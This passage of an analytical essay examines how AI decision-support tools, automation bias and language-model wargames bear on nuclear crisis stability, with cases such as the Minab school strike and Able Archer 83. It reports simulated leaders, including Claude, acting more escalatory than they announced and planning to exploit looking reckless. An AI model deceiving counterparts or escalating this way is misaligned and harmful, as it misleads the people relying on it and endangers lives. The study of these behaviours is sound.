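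The harm from indecision depends on the situation. A president who freezes during a missile alarm leaves the country's own missiles in their silos, which is the right choice if enough weapons would survive an attack. Indecision is more dangerous during a conventional war, because commanders continue with their existing plans, including any that threaten the other side's nuclear forces.

### What decision-support systems do to the data

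Armed forces hope to solve the problem of overload with decision-support systems. This software gathers, ranks or interprets information, or proposes options, for a human who decides. SIPRI distinguishes three functions in its 2025 analysis of AI outside nuclear weapon systems. Descriptive systems organise data, for instance by plotting the twelve launchers on a map. Predictive systems estimate what will happen next, such as where the launchers will be tomorrow. Prescriptive systems recommend an action, such as sending a drone to look at them.

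SIPRI argues that these tools can raise the risk of nuclear war even if they have no connection to nuclear weapons, because they influence what leaders believe about a conflict that could turn nuclear. Russia's Iskander system, for example, launches short-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. A tool that ranked Iskander units only by their conventional value could lead commanders to attack part of Russia's nuclear force without intending to. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which the side that acts doesn't expect its action to escalate the conflict.

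A photograph, a radio intercept and a radar track that mean little separately may identify a missile unit when combined. However, combining data can also remove information that a leader needs.

More data can still lack context. Software may flag the launchers' departure as abnormal because its data doesn't include the military parade planned for the following week. An analyst who reads the local newspapers would know about the parade, but a commander who sees only the software's alert would not. SIPRI adds that when a model's reasoning is opaque, its users can't easily find out what it left out.

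A display can also hide uncertainty. Suppose a map symbol marks a nuclear missile unit that is preparing to fire. The symbol might rest on five inferences: that the vehicles are launchers, that they belong to a particular unit, that the unit has nuclear warheads, that the picture is recent, and that the activity around the vehicles is preparation for launch. If each inference is 90% likely to be right and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is only about 59% (0.9⁵). On the screen, the symbol may look just like one that is almost certainly correct.

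The way software presents information can affect a leader's decision even when the software recommends nothing. SIPRI warns that layout and wording can lead a decision-maker towards escalatory conclusions, and that people may overestimate a system because they can talk to it in ordinary language. SIPRI expects AI to be good at predicting where a missile will land but poor at inferring what a government intends.

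Agreement between systems can also mislead leaders. If three models learned from the same data, or one takes another's output as its input, they may all make the same mistake. A leader would then have one source that looked like three. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, recommends training such models differently and running them without exchanging results. Those precautions would catch some errors in the models, but not an error in a database that they all consult.

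SIPRI's analysis explains how these failures could happen but doesn't measure how often they do, which depends partly on whether users notice the software's mistakes.

### Do people notice the machine's mistakes?

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system, which can persist even when other information contradicts the system. People may act on its bad advice, or fail to act because it raised no alarm.

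Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to test how people respond to advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

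After AI advice, people with the least AI background changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at about 25% among people with more background, then fell to about 16% among those with the most. These figures include changes to both right and wrong answers, so they measure reliance on AI rather than error. They still suggest that a brief introduction to AI could make officers rely on it more without making them better at judging when it is wrong.

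Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

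The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when the instructions described it as still being tested. The matched public switched about equally often under both descriptions. Cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct AI advice, so their training may have reduced one kind of mistake without affecting the other.

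Training may not explain the difference. The cadets took the survey three years after the public did, and had been much better at identifying aircraft in the practice rounds, though the researchers adjusted for this. Horowitz himself told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now." The survey also carried no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft.

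Tao's experiment more closely resembled a nuclear decision. In it, 113 people faced five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators and a time limit of one minute and 45 seconds. Participants estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and chose whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what had happened. In the fifth, the indicators suggested little danger, but participants with an AI adviser also received its estimate of a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and its recommendation to strike.

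The launch rate was 31.4% among people whose AI adviser had been reliable in the earlier crises, 8.8% among those with no AI adviser, and 9.1% among those who had seen the AI make one obvious mistake earlier. Seeing a single mistake seems to have removed nearly all of the AI adviser's effect on the launch rate.

Under the launch formula, many participants who launched were wrong to do so, even if they had good reason to believe the AI. A 67% chance of attack justifies striking only if starting a nuclear war by mistake would be less than about twice as bad as waiting and being struck first. Some participants may have accepted the AI's recommendation without considering what its estimate implied.

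The effect is large, but the percentages correspond to only roughly 11, 3 and 4 people, and 68% of participants reported no significant relevant expertise. Tao also had no group that received the same warning from a human adviser, so participants may simply have trusted an adviser that had been right four times.

Tao thinks the effect could be weaker in reality, because senior officials might think harder and be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. It could also be stronger, because they would be under more stress and might have worked with a reliable system for years rather than for four short exercises. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. Officers might therefore be least prepared to question a nuclear warning tool that had worked well for ten years.

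### AI in the Iran war, and the school at Minab

The largest recent test of decision-support systems was the American war with Iran in 2026. Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied on the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff choose and track targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war with Iran, about 20 people in one Army corps used Maven to match a targeting operation that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which is built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign.

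On 28 February, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base.

The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the mistake. Central Command officers had worked out the target's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the probable cause was an error on the target list.

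Evidence that the site had changed was available. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and that the school had brightly painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), an American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a report that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to square with the commercial images, unless the staff's images were older than that or too unclear to show the changes.

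People also removed or ignored checks that might have caught the error. CNN's sources, quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said that senior officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, including from ten people to one at Central Command. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site, though according to the Los Angeles Times it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions.

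Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry also blamed over-reliance on AI. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, because software can work as designed while its users rely on it for a check it was never meant to perform.

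Most of this comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not published its findings. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold the report at least until after the elections.

People had put the false label in the database years earlier, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that AI mistook a school for a military base. These accounts also don't establish whether software or staff first recommended the site for the opening day. AI probably contributed by helping planners prepare target lists in minutes instead of hours, which left people less time to notice a mistake, and by leading some of them to wrongly believe that a machine was checking for mistakes. Even so, the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list, so a slower campaign might have struck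 the same site.

Minab was also a failure of situational awareness at the second level. An American analyst had perceived the changes, but the people choosing targets never connected that observation to the entry in their database, so more satellite imagery would not have fixed the problem.

The same failure could be far more dangerous in a war between nuclear powers. If an adversary had moved nuclear warheads into a depot that an American database still listed as an ordinary ammunition store, it could mistake an American strike on the depot for the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear arsenal. American leaders would think they had hit a conventional target, and might not understand why the adversary was putting its nuclear forces on alert.

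### When more data prevents alarm

Better analysis can also stop a government from misreading something harmless. Suppose an adversary's launchers would certainly leave their garrison in the week before an attack, but also leave for exercises in one week out of four. Seeing them leave multiplies the odds of an attack by four. If the chance was 0.1% beforehand, it rises to about 0.4%. A government that wrongly believed exercises took place in only one week out of 100 would multiply the odds by 100 and put the chance at about 9%, more than 20 times the correct figure.

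Software is well suited to the tedious work of keeping such a record. It can log every movement for years and show an analyst that this week's activity resembles thirty earlier exercises. Rhombus Power claims to have calmed an India–Pakistan flare-up, which would be an example of this kind of benefit. But such a record can also mislead, because an attacker can disguise its preparations as a routine exercise.

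New sensors start with no record of past activity for comparison. They may reveal movements that have gone on unseen for decades, and leaders could mistake these for a change in the adversary's behaviour. A government would be safer if it used a new system for a while in peacetime before relying on it in a crisis.

Hersman and colleagues accept that monitoring nuclear forces could be highly stabilising if it confirmed that an adversary was not preparing to attack. They add that governments would have to choose carefully between open and secret methods. If both sides know about satellite monitoring, a government can show restraint by leaving its launchers parked in the open. A hidden cyber intrusion might provide the same information, but if the adversary discovered it during a crisis, it could cause the alarm that monitoring was supposed to prevent.

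Software can also check the intelligence behind a decision. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence on each target and flag inconsistencies, a person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times. The person said these functions had already caught some anomalies. Some Central Command staff had wrongly assumed they already had this check. It could make strikes safer, provided that commanders allow time to investigate what it flags and don't treat the absence of a flag as proof that the intelligence is right.

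States with vulnerable arsenals may be the least likely to allow that time. Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident a government is that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. A government that fears losing its weapons has more reason to want fast warnings and recommendations from AI. It also has the most to lose if the AI mistakes an exercise for an attack.

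## How can leaders know what an adversary intends?

A leader's intentions are harder to discover than a country's weapons because they are private and can change quickly. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy leaned towards an air strike, but within a week he had chosen a blockade. If a spy had accurately reported his thinking to Moscow on the first day, the report would have been out of date by the end of the week.

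Leaders can't reliably learn an adversary's intentions by asking, because the adversary's leaders often gain by lying. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that this is one reason why states fight even when both would be better off with a deal. Each side knows how willing it is to fight and has an incentive to exaggerate. If a state says it would go to war over an island, its adversary can't tell from the statement alone whether it would fight or back down.

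### What makes a signal believable

Robert Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence about intent in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal gets its meaning from convention, so a deceptive state can send it as easily as an honest one. An index is behaviour that observers believe is tied to what a state can or will do, which makes it harder to fake. China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first is a signal. Its long practice of storing most warheads apart from their missiles was an index, because crews can't launch a surprise attack with warheads still in a depot. But a state that knows which indices its rival watches may try to fake them.

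Fearon's answer to the problem of lying was the costly signal, an action that would hurt a state too much to take as a bluff. The harm can come at once, for instance when a state moves troops, or only if the state later backs down. Kennedy sent the second kind of signal on 22 October 1962, when he announced on television that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba as a Soviet attack and would retaliate against the Soviet Union. After that, doing nothing would have damaged his credibility at home and abroad.

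The value of a signal depends on how often a bluffer would send it. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 20% chance that an adversary would fight over the island. If every state willing to fight would issue a threat, and 80% of bluffers would too, hearing the threat raises the chance only to 24%. If every state willing to fight would also take a more burdensome step, but only 10% of bluffers would, seeing that step raises the chance from 20% to 71%.

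Even a costly signal can fail if the other side misreads it. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that people tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe, see an adversary's behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is, and assume that their own peaceful intentions are clear to the adversary. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, adds overconfidence and the "illusion of validity", an unjustified faith in a judgement because the evidence seems to fit it. Like Narang and Sagan, she worries most about newer nuclear states under personal rule.

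### The security dilemma

Two states that want only to be safe can still frighten each other, because the steps one takes to protect itself make the other less secure. This is called the security dilemma. Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when offensive weapons look the same as defensive ones.

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying SS-20 missiles that could hit Western Europe. NATO responded with a plan to put American Pershing II missiles in West Germany from late 1983. NATO governments presented the Pershing IIs as a way to restore deterrence. Soviet officials feared that the missiles could destroy command centres around Moscow in under ten minutes, although the United States said their range was too short. Soviet planners couldn't tell the missiles' purpose from their design, so they had to guess it.

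### Why leaders leave red lines vague

Governments could make their intentions clearer by announcing exactly what would lead them to use nuclear weapons, but most choose not to. Britain, for example, is deliberately ambiguous about when, how and at what scale it would consider using them. If a government draws a precise red line, an adversary knows how far it can safely go. Once the line is crossed, the government's leader must also either act, even in circumstances nobody foresaw, or lose credibility.

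A vague red line deters some actions short of it, but an adversary may also cross it without knowing. This is more dangerous when the two sides have different ideas about what counts as a warning.

Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that Russia and Western states mean different things by deterrence. Russia's defence ministry defines "strategic deterrence" as a coordinated system of measures, some using force and some not, that keeps another state from inflicting strategic damage. The system operates continuously, in peace and in war. Under this definition a limited strike can be deterrence, whereas in most Western thinking a strike means deterrence has failed. Moscow could therefore attack a single base as a warning to stop, and Washington could take the attack as the start of a larger war.

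Zatsepina expects AI to make such differences worse, because each state will build its own assumptions into its software. A system trained mainly on Western crises might classify Russian coercive signalling as preparation for an all-out attack, even when it is working as designed. She bases her analysis on Russian doctrine and official statements, and makes no claim about what AI Russia actually uses in nuclear decisions.

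### Operation RYAN and Able Archer 83

In 1981 the Soviet Union began a large effort to infer intent from indicators, called RYAN after the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war, and the KGB and Soviet military intelligence ordered their stations abroad to look for signs. Officers in London had to watch for lights on late in government offices and unusual numbers of official cars. Moscow also had them track changes in the price paid to blood donors, apparently unaware that British donors were unpaid.

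We know much of this from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He said his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming but reported alarming details because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took the reports as grounds for more concern.

The indicators were also weak evidence. Officials work late because of budgets, strikes and elections, and any of these could light the windows and fill the car parks. If one innocent cause can produce a dozen indicators, seeing all of them provides little more evidence than seeing one. The KGB also asked mostly for signs that fitted an attack, and a list of such signs can't show how often they appear in an ordinary month.

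The KGB also had a computer model that compared Soviet with American power. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by a US president's intelligence advisory board that the government released in 2015, describes its roughly 40,000 weighted factors. The model fixed American power at 100. Soviet officials considered their country safe at 60 or above, though they preferred 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

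The program measured the relative strength of the two countries, not American intent. Its users assumed that the United States would become more likely to attack as the Soviet Union grew weaker. Poor Soviet economic growth could therefore lower the score and make an attack seem more likely even if American intent hadn't changed.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the move from conventional to nuclear war. That year's exercise included new message formats and periods of radio silence. Soviet planners had reason to suspect exercises, since the Soviet Union had used them to prepare its invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. During Able Archer, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe,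 noticed the activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response.

How close this came to war is still disputed. A US intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. The advisory board disagreed in 1990, and thought the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger without realising it. Among historians, Nate Jones, who got many of the records declassified, considers the danger real, but Simon Miles, who worked in former Soviet-bloc archives, argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet officials knew it was an exercise and that RYAN was less developed than popular accounts suggest.

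The evidence for the alert is much stronger than the evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack. A government that put the chance of attack at 1% might order the same precaution as one that put it at 50%. American analysts in 1983 had the same trouble interpreting the Soviet alert that Soviet analysts had interpreting the exercise, and historians with far better records still disagree. If Perroots had advised a matching alert, each side would have given the other a new reason to worry.

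### How AI can weaken signals

AI can make some costly signals easy to imitate. Kennedy's broadcast was informative because only Kennedy could make it. Suppose, as in the example above, that an adversary's televised commitment would raise the chance that it will fight from 20% to 71% if it were certain to be genuine. If there is also a 30% chance that someone would circulate a convincing fake when the leader had made no such speech, the same video raises the chance of fighting to only about 40%. This also harms honest leaders, who may have to take a more dangerous step to be believed. Leaders could confirm a speech by hotline, but a public commitment also has to convince allies and voters, who have no hotline.

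Automation can also make it unclear whether anyone intended an action. If an autonomous drone fires on a submarine, its owner may have ordered the attack, allowed it in general terms or not expected it at all. The submarine's crew can't tell which, and a denial is weak evidence because the owner would call it an accident in every case. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, connects this to Schelling's threats that leave something to chance, since less human control and more disinformation would add an element of chance that neither government chose. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the power to decide to launch a nuclear war. That agreement gives each side some reason to treat a nuclear launch as a human decision, but it doesn't help them judge whether an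 attack by a conventional drone was intended.

### The "synthetic foresight" argument

Generative AI can also produce detailed accounts of what an adversary is planning. James Johnson, who teaches strategy at the University of Aberdeen, argues in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026) that these accounts could be more dangerous than missing information. He distinguishes forecasting, which uses data to estimate how likely an event is, from foresight, which imagines a range of possible futures so that planners are less surprised, without claiming that any of them will happen. A generative system can attach a percentage to an imagined future, and a leader may mistake it for a forecast. Johnson calls the result synthetic foresight and expects it to cause harm in three ways.

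First, it may make unlikely disasters seem normal. If a planning tool keeps generating scenarios in which China responds to American naval movements with nuclear weapons, staff may start to plan as though China probably would. Johnson thinks the training data makes this more likely because scholars write far more about escalation than about crises that subsided.

The software may also label an ambiguous action as if its meaning were clear. In Johnson's example, Iran designed its 2025 retaliation against an American base in Qatar to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognised the restraint, but Johnson thinks an AI system might have recorded only aggression. He reports no test of this guess.

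The last mechanism is a feedback loop in which forecasts help to cause what they predict. Johnson illustrates it with a fictional crisis over Taiwan in 2028. An American system estimates an 82% chance of Chinese missile strikes, so American forces disperse. A Chinese system detects the dispersal and estimates a 91% chance of an American strike, so China mobilises its missile brigades. The American system then raises its estimate to 95%.

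Bayes' rule shows why that final increase is a mistake. Going from 82% to 95% assumes that China was about four times as likely to mobilise with a plan to attack as without one. But if China would have mobilised in response to the American dispersal either way, the mobilisation is no evidence about its original plan, and the estimate should stay at 82%. China's intentions may have changed after the dispersal, but that calls for a different response, because the United States might be able to reverse the change by standing its forces down.

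People can make this error without AI, as RYAN showed. AI might add speed and a convincing presentation, and the evidence on how leaders would react to those is mixed. In Tao's experiment, described in the previous section, people who had seen an AI adviser succeed were much more likely to follow its advice to strike. But Johnson himself cites a 2024 Taiwan wargame in which players delayed decisions to question the AI's reasoning. The security scholar Christopher Whyte also ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals, according to VCU, his university. Participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when an AI system had authority to decide. When AI was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in crises without it.

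### Could AI help leaders see the other side's view?

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler are more hopeful about AI. As Zatsepina summarises their 2024 article, they think it could work through a wider range of scenarios and help leaders understand an adversary's motives and possible red lines. A frightened leader tends to settle on one explanation, usually a hostile one, whereas software that feels no fear could keep several in view. Holmes and Wheeler want AI to assist rather than replace human judgement, partly because, as Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* reports, it can't experience the fear or trust that influences the leaders it is meant to explain.

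Such a tool could have helped the KGB in 1983. An analyst could have asked it to describe what NATO would be doing if Able Archer were only an exercise, then to list observations that would distinguish an exercise from an attack. Civilian evacuations or a recall of soldiers on leave, for example, would have been better evidence of a planned attack than lit windows. The analyst could also have asked how the Soviet aircraft alert would look to Washington.

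Zatsepina objects that stabilising uses of AI depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which rivals seldom have. This is a serious objection to shared crisis-management systems, but less so to perspective-taking, which one government can do without its adversary's cooperation. The shortage of data on nuclear crises is a harder problem for the proposal, and Holmes and Wheeler accept that modellers can't easily include what they don't know. A model may describe Kim Jong Un's fears fluently while mostly repeating what foreigners have written about him.

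The hopeful and pessimistic arguments can both be right, because much depends on what the user asks for. Users are less likely to become falsely certain about China's plans if they ask for three explanations, with the evidence that would count against each, than if they ask for the single most likely plan. But leaders under pressure usually want one answer, and staff may cut the other two explanations from the briefing.

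### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Several researchers have had language models play national leaders, which gives some evidence of how well the models read an opponent. In the best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. In each game, the two players led invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

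Each turn had three stages. The model first assessed the situation and the opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next action, and finally announced an intention and chose an action. The action didn't have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions.

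| Model | Predictions within 50 points of the opponent's action | Predictions at least 200 points too low | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 6% | 85 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 11% | 97 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 8% | 149 points |

These figures are hard to interpret because the scale is uneven. Near the bottom, a prediction of a diplomatic protest (3 points) is within 50 points of a border incursion (50). Near the top, confusing a nuclear threat (350) with a limited nuclear strike (450) is an error of 100 points, even though the two options are next to each other. The share of predictions that were far too low matters most, since a leader who badly underestimates an opponent may be taken by surprise.

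Claude's announced intentions were much less reliable above low levels of escalation. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels, 27% at the middle levels, which include nuclear threats and limited nuclear strikes, and 40% at the highest. At the middle levels, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. In its assessments, GPT-5.2 attributed this to Claude's poor self-control and didn't consider that it might be deliberate. Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 was explaining Claude's behavior in terms of its own preference for consistency. The games also included random accidents that made an action more escalatory than the side had chosen, and only that side knew it was an accident. Some models then planned to benefit from looking reckless, which is one reason a real government might doubt a claim that a strike was accidental.

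GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Twelve games had a fixed end between turns 12 and 20, and the other nine could run for 40 turns. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Its average action rose from 78 points to 200, while Claude's and Gemini's barely changed. Opponents that had learned to expect restraint from GPT-5.2 misjudged what it would do. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often failed to carry out its threats, so it predicted a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes.

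Payne concludes that a model's restraint in one setting doesn't show how it will behave in another. His results support that, but they don't show that the deadline alone caused the change. The games with deadlines also had more alarming stories, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the two. In one story, whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, losing meant the destruction of the regime. Territory at the deadline decided the winner, so a losing side had nothing left to protect.

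The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing badly. This may reflect their training, but a concession would usually have lost them territory.

### Threatening nuclear use and using nuclear weapons

News coverage of Payne's study treated nuclear threats and nuclear use as the same thing. AI Frontiers wrote that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", and defended the New York Post's headline claim that AI models are more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't support that comparison.

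The confusion is understandable, because the study contains two different figures of 95%. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, in 95% of games. At least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use, also in 95% of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) used the first figure in its headline and quoted Payne giving the second.

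Even the second figure includes some threats. Payne counted every action scored at 450 or more, and two of the options above that level are threats to destroy cities. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If all three were in separate games that never went beyond threats, 17 of the 21 games would still have included nuclear use. So the models used nuclear weapons in most games, but usually in limited strikes.

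All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and each time a random accident in the game raised it to the maximum. Opponents reduced their level of escalation after only about a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

### Do other studies find the same?

Concern about language models in wargames dates mainly from 2024, when Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, the same model ran eight invented nations, which chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. All five models tested escalated suddenly and in no clear pattern. The escalation sometimes reached nuclear use. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback escalated the most severely. Those models are long out of date, so the study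 is now mainly of historical interest.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model they chose because it had little safety training. They added an instruction of fewer than 50 words telling the model to write down ways to reduce the risk of escalation before acting. Average escalation fell by 57%, and nuclear actions, already rare, disappeared. Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is too early to call for restrictions on off-the-shelf models in national security work. The result covers one model in one scenario. It also shows that a short instruction can strongly influence the outcome, so an instruction to win at all costs might greatly increase escalation.

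*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions about nuclear policy. In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. The researchers asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the crisis prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others.

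The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. But an analyst who used such a model to predict North Korea's behaviour might mistake a common belief repeated by the model for a finding, which is the error Jervis warned about.

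Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language a model reasons in can affect how often it recommends a nuclear launch. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game, against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In another test with English instructions, telling it to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launch recommendations from 93% to 37%. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

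GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, so its results show how much depends on the design.

| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Arms and Influence* | Long crisis, no deadline | 17% of games |
| *AI Arms and Influence* | Crisis with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Final move against a defenceless opponent | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

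Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of answers. A model that chose nuclear use on 2% of its turns would do so at least once in about 36% of games lasting 22 turns, roughly the average without a deadline, so the 17% is consistent with the last row. The same rate would produce nuclear use in only about 20% of games lasting 11 turns, the average with a deadline, but GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in all its games with a deadline. Something in the situation, such as the stakes, the rules for winning or the absence of retaliation, must have caused its behaviour there and in Touchent's board game.

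Leo Keay tries to make the situations more realistic in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank. He gives an AI model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then runs scenarios hundreds of times, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. In these simulations, a side tends to use nuclear weapons when it is about to lose the conventional war, not when its survival is at stake. Nuclear use usually stays limited, and most wars end in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Keay reports that his exercises with human players led to similar conclusions, but he had built lessons from such exercises into the simulation, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if the two methods were independent.

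### What the games can show about human leaders

Games between models can't show how often human leaders would use nuclear weapons, because a model doesn't fear for its family or have to govern a ruined country afterwards. The models in Payne's tournament made arguments about credibility and escalation much like Schelling's, but their training data probably includes his work and that of many writers he influenced, so the similarity doesn't independently confirm that leaders think this way.

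Direct comparisons with people are more informative, though there are few of them. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models and a group of MBA participants the same four simulations and menus of actions. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national security experts. Their own benchmark has no human answers, so it can't show whether a model whose answers are consistent on 43% of prompts does worse than a panel of generals would.

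The games are more useful for finding possibilities that planners have missed than for making predictions. Payne's deadline games suggest that a long record of restraint can mislead an opponent when circumstances change. Historians or designers of human wargames could look for the same pattern. Keay's stated aim is also to explore possible routes to escalation, not to predict which one a crisis will take.

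The studies give more direct evidence about AI advisers. If a president's staff asked a language model what Beijing intended, the answer could depend on the wording of the question, the language the model reasoned in, and chance. Staff could ask several times and report how much the answers varied, but consistent answers can still be wrong. In the crisis scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

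Payne thinks simulations could become a powerful tool if researchers first check them against known patterns of human reasoning. Famous crises make a poor test, because a model trained on the history of 1962 can simply repeat that Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. Researchers could test models more fairly on crises whose records are still secret, or by having them predict the outcome of current events before anyone knows it. Governments could run the first kind of test privately, since they hold the records of what their own leaders intended.

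## How far can leaders trust what they see and hear?

The more reliable a source is, the more its report should change a leader's mind. If a spy who has been right for ten years and an anonymous social media account both report that an adversary is loading nuclear warheads onto missiles, the leader should give the spy's report much more weight. Trust is therefore a separate condition from information, since a leader can have excellent evidence and still go wrong by not believing it.

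A leader's trust in a source is calibrated when it matches how often the source is right. Better forgeries make leaders more likely to trust too much and believe false reports, while publicity about forgeries makes them more likely to trust too little and reject true ones.

### What suspicion costs

Suppose a president receives a recording of an enemy general ordering nuclear warheads out of storage. Beforehand, the president put the chance of such an order at 10%. If the general gave the order, there was a 50% chance that a recording would surface. If he didn't, any recording must be a forgery.

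In 1,000 crises like this one, the general would give the order in 100, which would produce 50 genuine recordings. If someone circulated a forged recording in 1% of the other 900 crises, there would be 9 forgeries, and about 85% of all recordings (50 of 59) would reflect a real order. If someone did so in 25% of those 900, there would be 225 forgeries, and only about 18% of all recordings (50 of 275) would reflect a real order.

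The president doesn't know how common forgeries are and has to guess.

| | President thinks forgeries are rare (1%) | President thinks forgeries are common (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| **They are rare** | Puts the chance of a real order at 85%, correctly | Puts it at 18% when it should be 85% |
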